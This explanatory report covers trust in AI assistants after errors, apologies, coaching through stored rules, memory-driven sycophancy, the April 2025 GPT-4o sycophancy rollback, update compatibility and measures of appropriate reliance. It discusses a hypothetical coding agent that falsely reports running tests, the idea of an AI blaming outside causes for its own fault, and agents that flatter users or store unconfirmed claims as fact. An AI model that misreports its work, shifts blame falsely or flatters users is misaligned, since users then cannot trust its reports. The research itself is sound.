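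Trust fell immediately after the error. It then recovered far more slowly than the reliability ratings did, and its recovery slowed over time. Some participants said they still distrusted the model after its later answers were correct.

This is more reasonable than it sounds. The reliability rating covered only the fourth answer, which was right, while the trust rating covered the model as a whole. After the error, the model had answered two of three questions correctly, or 67%. That share rose to 90% after ten questions and 95% after 20. Trust based on this record would also have dropped sharply and then recovered at a slowing rate, much as in the Beta model. To tell whether participants were too harsh, we would need to compare their trust with the record.

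Each participant also received one of three aids meant to reduce the effect of errors on trust. These were confidence scores, an explanation of what the system could do, or a way to give feedback and exert some control. Trust recovered equally with all three. Because every participant had an aid, the study can't show whether any of them was better than no aid, and with about 23 people per aid it could have missed moderate differences between them. Martell and colleagues warn that early errors may damage trust permanently, but a single session of 20 questions is too short to show that.

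Repeated failures are harder to recover from. The World Economic Forum's *Here's why we struggle to trust robots after a few mistakes* (2023) describes a study in which a robot tried apologies, denials, explanations and promises, none of which fully restored trust after three mistakes. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), which reviews such experiments, reports that trust drops more sharply when a robot breaks a promise than after simpler attempts at repair. An assistant should therefore be slow to promise that a mistake won't happen again. The next conversation may start without the correction unless someone has made it carry over.

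### Does an apology help?

Chatbots apologise readily, and people prefer some kinds of apology to others. In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) showed 162 people conversations in which a chatbot got a booking time wrong, invented a citation, or suggested nursing or teaching as a career to a woman who liked problem solving. Participants then chose the apology they preferred from each pair they were shown. A rote apology was just "I'm sorry", an empathic one focused on the harm to the user, and an explanatory one gave a cause. The corrected answer that followed was always the same.

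People generally preferred explanations, but they favoured empathy after the biased career advice and had no clear preference after the invented citation. They rated the three mistakes about equally severe, at 3.69 out of 7 for the citation, 3.43 for the wrong booking time and 3.27 for the bias. However, they were significantly more willing to trust the chatbot's next answer after the booking mistake than after either of the others.

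The chatbot's explanation for the booking error was more useful than its explanation for the citation error. It blamed the booking error on a difference in time zones, which gives the user a reason to check other bookings made from abroad. For the citation error, it explained that it generates responses from patterns in its training data without checking them. That is also true of its good answers, so the explanation doesn't help users decide which answers to doubt. This may be why explaining the citation error had no advantage, although the experiment didn't test this possibility.

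Preferring an apology also doesn't mean relying on the assistant again. A paper in *AI & Society*, summarised in OwnYourAI's *Apologizing artificial intelligence*, measured reliance by how much weight people gave to advice, as Logg and colleagues did. Participants estimated people's weight or attractiveness from pictures, with advice from an AI or a human expert. The advisor gave several accurate estimates, then made a large error and either apologised or did not.

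After an error and an apology, the weight people gave to the advice fell by 0.45 for the AI and 0.34 for the human expert. If the advice was 20 pounds above someone's first guess, they would move about nine pounds less towards the AI's estimate than before the error, and about seven pounds less towards the expert's. The larger drop for the AI was in how much people used the advice, as their stated confidence in it didn't fall significantly more for the AI than for the expert.

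A simple apology from the AI had no significant benefit. When people were estimating weight, adding a reason helped, and blaming something outside the AI restored more reliance than blaming the AI itself. Yet the two reasons were similar. One was that the tool didn't yet support certain features of the image, and the other was that the information fed into the AI hadn't included similar images. Both give the user reason to expect trouble with the next unusual image.

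Other experiments give conflicting results about blame. In *Owning Mistakes Sincerely*, 37 people thought AI agents more intelligent and likeable when the agents accepted blame than when they shifted it to others. *How should intelligent agents apologize to restore trust*, in which 193 people invested on an AI agent's advice, may reconcile these results. As Ashktorab and colleagues summarise it, human-like agents regained more trust by blaming themselves, and machine-like agents by blaming circumstances. Either result could apply to a chat assistant that writes "I" but has no face or voice.

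After a mistake, an explanation may keep more people using an AI assistant than an apology does. TU Dortmund reports a 2026 experiment in which conversational agents failed and then responded to 261 people in different ways. Apologies, follow-up questions and explanations of the system's output restored stated trust about equally well, but significantly more people went on using the agents that gave explanations.

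### Failures of competence and failures of integrity

All these apologies were for getting something wrong. Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004), in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, found that an apology can backfire when the failure looks dishonest. In their first study, 200 students watched a job interview with a tax accountant whose former employer had accused her of filing an incorrect return. Some heard that she hadn't known the tax rules (a failure of competence), and others that she had done it on purpose (a failure of integrity). She either apologised and took responsibility or denied the accusation and blamed office politics. Students then rated her from 1 to 7.

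| Accusation | Response | Perceived integrity | Likelihood of hiring her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Didn't know the rules | Apology | 5.32 | 4.56 |
| Didn't know the rules | Denial | 4.27 | 4.22 |
| Did it on purpose | Apology | 2.73 | 3.57 |
| Did it on purpose | Denial | 4.39 | 4.45 |

An apology admits guilt and also signals that the person means to do better. Kim and colleagues argue that which of these counts for more depends on what people infer from a single act. Skilled people have bad days, so one poor performance is weak evidence of incompetence, and a promise to improve is believable. But people expect honest people never to cheat, so one dishonest act seems to reveal a dishonest person. Later good behaviour doesn't remove that impression, because dishonest people also behave well when it suits them.

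A plain apology does little to restore trust in an AI, perhaps because some people expect a working machine to almost never make mistakes. To someone who believes this, one error is as damning as one lie, and an apology mostly confirms that the AI is faulty.

Suppose a coding agent reports that it ran the tests when it didn't. It may have lost track of its work or taken a shortcut, and the user usually can't tell which. By Kim and colleagues' reasoning, an apology will do little to restore trust, and a denial would be a second false report. Neither response changes how far the user can rely on the agent's next report.

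If an agent completes 90 of 100 jobs and reports all ten failures, every "done" is true. If it reports five of the failures as done, then 5 of its 95 reports of success (about 5%) are false, and the user can't tell which five. The response therefore has to be broader than for a misread date. The user should stop relying on the agent's reports for any task and check the files and test results that the agent didn't write. The user can regain confidence by counting verified reports, as with the old contracts. After 59 without a false one, the user can be fairly sure that the rate of false reports is below 5%.

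Honestly explaining a deliberate choice can also reduce trust. In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025) sent 44 students on simulated military missions behind a guide, which was a robot for half of them and a human soldier for the rest. Each guide led them close to an explosion. After one mission, the guide explained, "My sensor was too weak to detect the explosive." After the other, the guide said it had chosen the quickest route because they were losing time. Students rated the guide from 1 to 5 at three points.

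| Explanation | Quality rated | Before the explosion | After it | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Error | Goodwill | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Error | Integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Choice | Ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Choice | Goodwill | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Choice | Integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

Explaining the error almost restored ratings of goodwill and integrity, but explaining the choice lowered goodwill further. The ratings didn't differ between the robot and the human, though with 22 people in each group, the study could have detected only a large difference. The result is awkward for an agent that skipped the tests to finish sooner, because people would respond better if it blamed a technical fault than if it told the truth.

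The evidence on apology and denial by machines isn't settled. Kox and colleagues note that some studies of robots match the 2004 pattern and others find the reverse. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes an experiment by Bai and Chen in which a robot strayed from a person's instructions. The robot repaired trust most when it blamed outside factors and least when it admitted a failure of integrity.

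### When AI catches a person's mistake

When an assistant corrects a person, others may trust that person less, even though the work turns out right. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) had 157 people play students choosing courses with a human adviser. In half the versions, the adviser at first missed that a course was invalid. Depending on the version, the adviser then found the problem in a rule book, asked an AI to check, or received an automatic warning from it. Every student ended up with a valid timetable.

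Participants who saw a mistake trusted the adviser less and were less willing to use the adviser again. They did not trust the AI more for catching it. The loss of trust looked somewhat smaller when the AI monitored automatically, but the difference could be due to chance. The AI was always right, which left little room for trust in it to vary, and only 109 people saw a version with AI.

It was reasonable for participants to rate the adviser lower, because missing an invalid course is evidence about the adviser. But they never saw the mistakes that other advisers might have let through. If clients react this way in practice, a firm that corrects errors in front of them will look worse than one that leaves errors in place. Its staff may also prefer to leave the AI off. The firm can make this less tempting by judging staff on the errors that reach clients, and by running the AI check before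 the client sees the work.

### Repairing trust without repairing the fault

If trust depends so much on wording, an assistant can regain it without getting any better. In the earlier example of 100 outputs with five errors, a user who checked 20 of them lost almost ten hours more than one who checked 80. If a bad error led someone to check 80 and a graceful apology brought them back to 20, they would lose that extra time, though they may well feel better about the assistant.

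Students' ratings of the robot guide's ability rose from 2.4 to 2.9 after it explained the explosion, even though they hadn't yet seen how its next instruction turned out. Its sensor was still as weak as before, so the next explosive would be no easier to detect. Some of the rise might have happened without an explanation, since every student heard one and there was no comparison group.

False accounts can also help the person who gives them. In a second study by Kim and colleagues, with 444 students, an official ruling later established whether the accountant was guilty. When she had filed the false return on purpose, students rated her integrity at 2.72 if she had lied about it and 2.63 if she had confessed. The researchers conclude that the penalty for lying may be too small to deter it. However, students' willingness to hire her was 2.82 if she had lied and 4.07 if she had confessed,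 so they did punish the lie when deciding whether to work with her.

According to OwnYourAI, the *AI & Society* paper raises the possibility that an AI is sometimes justified in blaming outside causes for its own fault, for example to keep a driver calm while using a navigation device. A calm driver is safer, and there may be no time for a full explanation. But the driver also has to decide whether to follow the next instruction, and a false excuse makes a faulty device seem reliable. The device could instead give a new route without mentioning the cause of the error, which would be just as calming and wouldn't mislead anyone.

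Not every attempt to restore trust is manipulative. In the experiment by Anthis and colleagues, after one error in ten, people bid much less for an AI tool than its record justified. They would benefit from a repair that raised their trust to match the tool's actual reliability. Sometimes matching trust to reliability means lowering it. If an assistant has misread dates in four scans out of ten, its report should leave the owner more wary of relying on it for scans than before, however well it apologises.

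After a mistake, the owner needs information that would be different if the fault were still there. An assistant can say "I'm sorry, I'll be more careful" whether or not the fault has been fixed. A corrected clause beside the original, or the results of running the ten scanned contracts again, would let the owner check. If the assistant still gets four of the ten dates wrong, the owner should keep reading the scans personally.

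## Correcting and coaching an assistant

Reading every scanned contract takes the owner a few minutes per contract, for as long as the firm signs contracts. Correcting the assistant once would take less time. The owner probably can't teach it to read faint print, but can tell it to write "unreadable, check the original" instead of guessing a date. Whether the assistant still follows that instruction next month depends largely on where it is stored.

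### Where a correction can go

Coaching means giving an assistant corrections, examples and standing instructions so that it does better next time. A correction can go to four places.

| Place | What it changes | How long it lasts | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The current conversation | The text the model is working from | Until the conversation ends | The assistant loses track of it in a long task, and the next conversation starts without it |
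| A stored memory or instruction file | Text that the software adds to later conversations | Until someone edits or deletes it | The assistant ignores it, applies it too widely, or follows another rule that contradicts it |
| An example library or tool | The examples and programs the assistant can use | Until someone replaces them | The assistant picks an unsuitable example or doesn't use the tool |
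| The model's training | The model itself, for everyone who uses it | Until a later version undoes it | Training rewards the wrong thing, or the fix causes errors elsewhere |

Only the last of these changes the model. In the other three, the software gives the same model extra text or something else to use. So an assistant can accept a correction on Monday and repeat the error on Tuesday if nothing carried the correction into the new conversation.

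The assistant usually writes its own memories, while the user writes the instruction file, so the user has more control over what the file contains. But rules in the file can still conflict. If one rule limits summaries to a page and another requires quoting every deadline in full, the assistant will have to break one of them when it summarizes a long contract. The user should decide in advance which rule takes priority.

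A tool can be more dependable than an instruction when the task is mechanical. For example, a small program could calculate the last day for giving notice from a contract's end date. It would do the arithmetic correctly every time, but the assistant would still have to use it and enter the right dates.

Users can influence training only indirectly, for instance by rating answers. The developer decides what to do with those ratings, and any change may take months to reach users or never come.

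### Do assistants act on what they store?

In an early experiment, the assistant had to work out the rule behind each correction. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, had the language model GPT-4 play a user who edited an assistant's drafts. This simulated user had hidden preferences that depended on the type of document, such as bullet points for encyclopedia pages and a story for young children when the source was a news article. After a substantial edit, the assistant wrote down a preference that could explain it. For each new document, it looked up the preferences it had recorded for the most similar earlier ones.

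The table shows how much the user edited over 200 documents, counted in words and parts of words.

| What the assistant learned | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One preference for all documents, from the first edits | 65,218 | 24,562 |
| One preference for all documents, revised continually | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| Preferences from similar documents (best version) | 32,974 | 8,391 |
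| The true preferences, supplied by the researchers | 6,573 | 1,851 |

Learning from similar documents cut editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails. For summaries, applying a single preference everywhere was worse than learning nothing, probably because a style that suits one type of document can make another worse. Even the best version did far worse than an assistant given the true preferences. An edit shows what the user changed but not why, so the assistant has to guess the reason unless the user states it.

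An assistant may also fail to follow a correctly stated rule. For *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) collected corrections that one person had given to coding agents over about two months. They then gave six models 19 tasks in which the preferences expressed in those corrections mattered, with 29 checks on whether the agent followed them. One preference was to delete temporary files before finishing.

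| What the agent received | Preferences followed |
|---|---|
| No rules | 31.6% |
| Past corrections retrieved by Mem0, a memory system | 42.5% |
| Only the rules relevant to the task | 54.0% |
| All the rules | 55.0% |
| The relevant rules, with their scope and a check on the result | 70.1% |

The agents broke almost half of the rules even when they were shown all of them. Some repeated a rule in their plan but then didn't follow it, while others treated it as less important than finishing the task. Removing the irrelevant rules didn't help, so a cluttered list doesn't seem to have been the main problem.

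The last row adds both a clear scope and a check, so we can't tell from it which mattered more. A larger test with simulated users separated their effects better. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol received the relevant rules as text, it broke at least one preference in 55.5% of its responses on one set of tasks. Checking its work and asking for revisions reduced this to 39.2%. Its task completion score hardly changed, from 78.2 to 78.5. An assistant can therefore get much better at working the way someone likes without getting more answers right.

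Feedback about the solutions themselves did improve the work in another test by Zhou and colleagues. After learning from 60 coding tasks, the same model scored 68.2 on new ones, compared with 62.8 without that experience. But the gain was just 1.6 points on the first attempt, and most of the benefit appeared only after the simulated user gave further feedback on the new task.

Tests of memory alone can miss an agent's failure to act on what it remembers. *DyadMem* (2026) examines whether agents remember how to work with a particular user. On average, agents answered questions about this better when they kept memories of working with that user as well as general ones. But an agent that can recall the owner's rule about unreadable dates may still guess the next unreadable date.

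### A procedure for coaching

Suppose the assistant drafts the firm's price quotes and keeps including sales tax in quotes to other businesses, which want the price before tax. Each time, the owner replies "wrong price" and gets a corrected quote. That solves the problem for one customer but doesn't tell the assistant what to do for the next. The owner could coach it in five steps:

1. **Name the error.** "You quoted $1,080, which includes the tax."
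2. **State the rule and where it applies.** "In quotes to businesses, give the price before tax. In quotes to private customers, include the tax."
3. **Give one right and one wrong example.** "For a $1,000 order from a business, '$1,000 plus tax' is right and '$1,080' is wrong."
4. **Store it.** The rule belongs in the instructions for quotes, where it won't affect anything else. The owner should read the stored wording and remove any older rule that contradicts it, such as "always give the full amount the customer will pay".
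5. **Test it on old and new cases.** In new conversations, the owner has the assistant redo some quotes it got wrong, some it got right, and some it has never seen.

The assistant got the quotes to private customers right before the correction, so an error in one of them now would show that it applies the new rule too widely. The unseen quotes show whether the rule works beyond the example. If the assistant gets a self-employed customer's quote wrong, the rule may need a clause on whether self-employed people count as businesses. A few successes in such a small test don't prove much.

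The system that Zhou and colleagues built does something similar automatically. Before using a check, it writes examples that follow the rule, examples that break it and examples to which it doesn't apply. In a separate request, a language model must then sort them correctly without seeing the intended answers. If the check still fails after three rounds of revision, the system keeps the rule only as guidance or leaves it inactive. This supports the procedure above somewhat, but only indirectly, because simulated users are likely to give clearer and more consistent corrections than a busy owner.

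### How soon coaching pays for itself

Suppose each wrong quote takes four minutes to fix and the assistant makes five a week. The error costs 20 minutes a week, so ten minutes of coaching pays for itself in half a week, if the correction holds. More generally, the payback time in weeks is

coaching time / (minutes per error × errors prevented per week)

Zhou and colleagues' results suggest how much a correction helps when it holds only some of the time. Their agents broke 68.4% of the preferences without rules and 45% with all the rules, about a third fewer. The table applies reductions like this to the five wrong quotes.

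| If the correction works as well as | Errors prevented per week | Payback time |
|---|---|---|
| A perfect fix | 5.0 | 0.5 weeks |
| Relevant rules with scope and a check | 2.8 | 0.9 weeks |
| All the rules as text | 1.7 | 1.5 weeks |
| Memories retrieved by Mem0 | 0.8 | 3.1 weeks |

These figures don't include the time to set up a check, and the firm's quotes may differ from coding tasks. Still, when an error is this frequent, even a correction that usually fails can save more time within a month than it takes to make.

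A correction that the assistant applies too broadly may never save time overall. Suppose a correction prevents 1.7 errors a week, saving about seven minutes, but also makes the assistant leave the tax out of two quotes a week to private customers. If each of those quotes takes six minutes to sort out, the owner loses five minutes a week overall.

Coaching also takes longer to save time overall when an error is rare. If an error wastes four minutes once a month, ten minutes of coaching takes two and a half months to make up, and the model may have changed by then. A rare error can be worth coaching if it is serious. Cutting the rate of wrong notice periods from 2% to 1% is easily worth ten minutes, but the owner still needs to make a short check.

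### When the assistant learns the wrong lesson

All this assumes that the user is right. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to put pleasing or agreeing with the user ahead of accuracy, and memory can make its effects last. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,600 tasks, 16 models and two programs for running personal agents. In each task, a scripted user made a doubtful claim in one conversation, and the researchers then asked related questions in a new one. One user insisted that it was never right to throw belongings away. The agent saved this as a preference and, when later asked for a decluttering guide for clients, advised them to catalogue everything they owned.

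Later answers relied on the user's claim in 68.1% of runs when the agent had saved it, compared with 35.6% when it hadn't. The agents chose what to save, so some of the difference could arise because they saved claims they were already more likely to rely on. But the gap was still 28.4 percentage points when Mao and colleagues compared runs of the same task. Saved claims also affected answers on unrelated subjects, where the rate was 43.4% when the claim had been saved and 17.8% when it hadn't.

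Newer models do much better. With one of the two programs, the rate fell from 70.8% for GPT-5.5 to 15.2% for GPT-6 Sol. Even among the latest models, the rate was 2.4 times as high when the agent had saved the claim. The wording of a note can add to the problem. In 38.8% of the runs, the agent recorded the claim with more authority than the user had given it, for example by presenting a passing opinion as a settled fact.

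An assistant can also store its own suggestions as the user's decisions. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) audited two agents' memories and found that 86 to 100% of the stored proposals that users had never accepted appeared as confirmed information. If the assistant once suggested that thirty days' notice was standard and the user didn't reply, it could months later treat that figure as something the user had agreed to.

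Taking back a claim in conversation has little effect if the note remains. Mao and colleagues compared several remedies on one model, MiniMax-M3. With the first of the two programs, later answers on the same subject relied on a claim in 36.3% of runs when nobody corrected it. This fell to 33.6% when the user took the claim back, 30.3% when the user asked the agent to correct or delete the note, and 27.8% when the user told it to treat every note as unverified. The last remedy could also make the agent rely less on correct notes.

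Asking the agent to fix its notes helped, even though about three-quarters of the saved claims remained. Deleting the note from memory by hand is safer, where the software allows it. Dating each rule and recording its source makes outdated rules easier to find. *DreamBench-SWE* (2026), a test for coding agents, uses the term "memory hygiene" for retrieving useful, current notes while suppressing stale or harmful ones. In its design, the system keeps a deleted note on record but stops using it, so a person can still look up the old rule.

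A mistaken correction can do harm even if the assistant stores nothing. Mao and colleagues cite 2025 work by Hong and colleagues in which even a mild question like "Are you sure?" could make a model change its answer. Suppose the assistant gets 90 of 100 notice periods right, and the owner asks "Are you sure?" about each one. If the assistant changes all ten wrong answers and half of the right ones, 45 of its 55 changes replace a right answer. The owner would learn very little from a change of answer, and would end up with more errors than before by accepting every change.

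It helps to challenge the assistant with evidence instead of doubt. For example, "Clause 14 says ninety days. Does that apply to renewal?" gives it something to compare with its answer. The owner should also check a correction against the contract before storing it, because an assistant that readily agrees won't catch the owner's mistakes.

### Learning from what users like

Developers can collect corrections and ratings from many users and train the next model on them. Researchers disagree about how useful this feedback is.

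Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied user feedback in two large collections of real conversations. Praise was an unreliable guide to quality, partly because some users praised a model for going along with improper requests. Liu and colleagues therefore concentrated on complaints. They had a stronger model write new answers, either from scratch or using the user's complaint, and trained two small models on the results.

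Using the complaints in training often helped on a test of short questions but hurt on a test of longer, more complex ones. One model scored 6.86 with the complaints and 6.38 without them on the short questions, but 23.4 with them and 28.0 without them on the complex ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that the complex requests were already clear, so a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes may have followed them less closely.

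Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that user feedback is better than such results suggest. They asked models to improve flawed answers with and without the user's feedback. On problems from real conversations, a large model fixed 70% without feedback and 89% with it, while a small model fixed 26% without feedback and 53% with it.

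However, another AI model, acting as judge, often preferred the answers written without feedback. When only the answer written with feedback fixed the problem, the judge chose it 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one. A developer who relied on that judge would conclude that feedback was useless or harmful.

The figures from real conversations are approximate, because the researchers also used a model to judge whether each problem was fixed, and people checking a sample often disagreed with its results. Agreement was much better in a second experiment, where the researchers planted the errors themselves. In that experiment, feedback raised the large model's success rate from 86.3% to 95.6% and the small model's from 42.7% to 77.9%.

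Don-Yehiya and colleagues show that users' complaints help a model repair the answers they complained about, but Liu and colleagues show that training on such repairs doesn't reliably make a model better at other questions. A user can therefore benefit from explaining what is wrong with an answer even if the explanation never improves the next model.

Much of the feedback shouldn't apply to everyone. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to sort it and judged only 47.9% relevant to all users who asked the same question. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the assistant should correct the recipe for that person without making it vegan for everyone else.

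#### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had to withdraw a model in 2025 after giving too much weight to what users liked. On 24 April, it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By 27 April, OpenAI had recognised the problem and changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. It began restoring the previous version the next day.

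OpenAI first attributed the sycophancy to focusing too much on short-term feedback, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a fuller account. During training, the company scores a model's answers on several measures, such as whether they are correct and whether users like them, and makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

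Ratings from users also affected OpenAI's decision to release the update. The company's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt "slightly off", but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release. It released the update because of the positive results and later called this the wrong decision.

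The ratings were probably not the only cause. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment. But ratings could have contributed, because a person may give a pleasant wrong answer a thumbs-up before finding out that it is wrong, and may never go back to change the rating. The owner can make a rating more useful by checking the answer against the contract first.

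### When an update makes old knowledge wrong

Even a successful update can cause trouble for people who have learned to work around the old model's weaknesses. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) point out in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* that a more accurate model can make a human-AI team perform worse if it errs where the old one didn't.

Suppose the firm has 100 contracts, 80 clean files and 20 scans. The old model gives the wrong notice period for ten of the scans and none of the clean files. The owner has learned to read the scans personally and rely on the assistant for the rest. The new model is better at scans but makes a few errors in clean files.

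| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in 80 clean files | 0 | 4 |
| Errors in 20 scans | 10 | 1 |
| Model's accuracy | 90% | 95% |
| Errors left after the owner reads the scans | 0 | 4 |
| Accuracy of owner and model together | 100% | 96% |

The upgraded model makes half as many errors, but the owner misses four instead of none because the owner's checks no longer cover the places where errors occur. If each missed error wastes four hours, the owner loses 16 hours because of the upgrade.

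Bansal and colleagues call an update compatible when it fits what users have learned from experience. A simple measure is the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model also gets right. In the example, the old model was right about 90 contracts. If the new model is wrong about four of those, all of them clean files, its compatibility is 86/90, or about 96%.

Bansal and colleagues found that standard training methods didn't produce compatible updates on three high-stakes tasks. They propose penalizing the new model during training for errors that the old model didn't make. A developer can increase this penalty to protect users' habits, which usually lowers accuracy somewhat, or reduce it to get the most accurate model. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) extends the idea by tailoring the update to each user, which improved the trade-off much more for some groups of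 users than for others.

Those experiments used classification models, which choose from a fixed set of answers. Compatibility is harder to define for an assistant that can word an answer in countless ways, and users of a commercial assistant usually can't choose how its developer trains it. But they can find out when the model has changed and repeat their tests. The owner should include the stored rules in those tests, since a rule that compensated for a weakness in the old model may be useless or harmful with the new one.

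In the example, testing only the scans would miss the problem, because the new model does better on them. Even a representative set of 20 contracts could easily miss it, because the new model errs on only 5% of clean files. After an update, it is therefore sensible to resume checking some of the work that the old model did reliably.

### Does control improve the results?

Coaching also gives people some control over an assistant, which can make them more willing to use it. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested how much control people need before they will accept an imperfect algorithm. In their first study, 288 people predicted high-school students' ranks on a maths test, from 0 to 100. They could use a statistical model that was off by an average of 17.5 points, and they earned more for accurate predictions.

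Only 32% of participants chose the model when they had to accept its predictions unchanged, but 76% chose it when they could adjust each prediction by up to ten points. In a later study with the same task, 47% chose the model when they couldn't adjust it and 71% when they could adjust it by ten points. Even a two-point adjustment was enough for 68% to choose it.

Control improved accuracy too, but mainly because more people used the model. In a fourth study, the researchers first assigned people to a method. Those who could change the model's predictions freely did worse than those who had to accept them. In a second round, people chose between methods, with these average errors:

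| Method chosen | Average error, in points |
|---|---|
| Adjusting the model by up to ten points | 17.9 |
| The model alone | 18.2 |
| Adjusting the model freely | 20.3 |
| Their own predictions | 24.5 |

The first two methods were about equally accurate. If 47% of people accepted a fixed model, 70% accepted an adjustable one, and everyone else predicted alone, the error rates in the table imply that allowing adjustments would reduce the overall average error from 21.5 points to 19.9. If everyone used the model unadjusted, the error would be 18.2. Limited control helps if people would otherwise reject a good algorithm, but it doesn't make the algorithm's predictions much better.

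People can even become more willing to use a model without getting better results. In the second study, people predicted how US states ranked by number of airline passengers. When they could overrule the model on ten of 20 states, 77% chose to use it, compared with 47% when they couldn't change anything. The two groups were about equally accurate, partly because some people who used the model made poor changes to its predictions.

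Being able to make changes also made people more forgiving. In the fourth study, people who had adjusted the model's predictions lost less confidence in their method when they learned how far off it had been, although they had done no better than those who used the model alone. This may keep people from giving up on a good model too soon, but it could also keep them relying on a poor one for too long.

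Participants in these studies had no information that the model lacked. The owner often has some, for example from a phone call in which the supplier agreed to a new price. Dietvorst and colleagues cite research in which supply-chain forecasters made predictions more accurate with large adjustments but not with small ones. An owner who changes "thirty" to "ninety" after reading the contract has better evidence than the assistant's summary. But changing a sales forecast because it feels low may make it worse.

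An owner who has just coached an assistant by writing ten careful rules may feel more confident in it even if it ignores half of them. Counting wrong quotes for a week before and a week after adding the rules would show whether the assistant has improved or the owner only likes it better.

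## Testing whether people rely on an assistant when they should

Counting wrong quotes shows whether the assistant has improved, but not whether people rely on it at the right times. An employee who accepts every quote without reading it will make fewer mistakes once the assistant does, even if the employee's judgment hasn't improved.

### Why surveys and accuracy aren't enough

The easiest test is to ask people how much they rely on the assistant, but what they say is only loosely related to what they do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported relying more on an AI did follow its advice more often, but the correlation was only 0.43, so their answers accounted for about 18% of the variation in their behaviour. Following advice more often is also an improvement only if the advice is right. Raees and Papangelis note that people may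 express great trust in a system just because it agrees with them.

Sixteen of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed measured the accuracy of people's final answers. This measure is more useful than a survey, but it depends on both the assistant's skill and the person's judgment. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) note in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that a new feature can raise accuracy just by making people accept more of the advice. Two features can therefore result in the same accuracy even if one makes people overrule the AI more often and the other makes them do so less.

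Counting how often people follow an assistant's advice doesn't measure whether they follow it when they should. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right on two-thirds of yes-or-no questions and a person who follows it two-thirds of the time. All of the person's final answers are right if they overrule only wrong advice, but just a third are right if they overrule only right advice.

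### Adopting good advice and resisting bad advice

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, propose two measures that separate these cases. People answer a question, see the AI's advice, and then answer again. Schemmer and colleagues leave out the questions on which the first answer and the advice agree, because nobody can tell whether someone who keeps such an answer is relying on the AI or on their own judgment. The measures are

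relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected by adopting right advice / all wrong first answers that met right advice

relative self-reliance = right first answers kept despite wrong advice / all right first answers that met wrong advice

We can call them the adoption rate and the resistance rate.

Suppose two users do the same 100 tasks. On 55 of them, the user's first answer and the assistant's are both right. Only the assistant is right on 25, only the user on 15, and neither on 5. Alone, each user would score 70% and the assistant 80%. One user is eager to take advice and the other is wary. Neither user changes an answer that the assistant agrees with.

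| | Eager user | Wary user |
|---|---|---|
| Adopts right advice | 20 of 25 (80%) | 15 of 25 (60%) |
| Resists wrong advice | 6 of 15 (40%) | 11 of 15 (73%) |
| Final accuracy | 55 + 20 + 6 = 81% | 55 + 15 + 11 = 81% |

A common alternative is to count how often people end up agreeing with correct advice. The eager user does so in 75 of 80 cases and the wary one in 70. But someone who never looked at the advice would still agree with it in 55 of the 80 cases, or 69%, so the count overstates how much everyone responds to the advice.

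The two users are equally accurate, but their errors may not be equally serious. Suppose each task is to decide whether a clause is risky, and that an overlooked risk wastes 240 minutes while a false alarm wastes ten. The table shows the time wasted by errors on the 40 disputed clauses in two situations. In one, the assistant's errors are all overlooked risks and the users' are all false alarms, and in the other, the reverse is true. The five clauses that both got wrong add the same amount to every row.

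| | Accuracy | Assistant overlooks risks | Assistant raises false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| User working alone | 70% | 250 minutes | 6,000 minutes |
| Wary user | 81% | 1,060 | 2,440 |
| Eager user | 81% | 2,210 | 1,290 |
| Accepting all advice | 80% | 3,600 | 150 |

When the assistant overlooks risks, the eager user's errors do about twice as much harm as the wary user's, and both would have done better without the assistant, even though it made them 11 points more accurate. When the assistant raises false alarms, both would have done better to accept everything. Real errors are rarely so one-sided, but a team that reports only accuracy can't tell which situation it is in.

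Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, score reliance by expected cost, though they test how AI models, rather than people, work with imperfect partners. They found that a model can react to evidence in the right direction and still choose an action that costs more than necessary. Claude Sonnet 5 changed or kept its behaviour as it should have in all 36 pairs of situations, but it chose the cheapest action in both situations in only 86% of the pairs. After a partner failed, for example, it bought a full guarantee when a cheaper contract would have been enough.

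### Judgment or habit

A high resistance rate can come from good judgment or from stubbornness. Someone who never changes an answer resists all wrong advice and adopts no right advice. Someone who always accepts the assistant's answer does the opposite, and someone who tosses a coin at each disagreement scores about 50% on both. The two rates add up to 100% in all three cases, so only the amount above 100% suggests that the person can tell good advice from bad. The eager user's rates add up to 120% and the wary user's to 133%.

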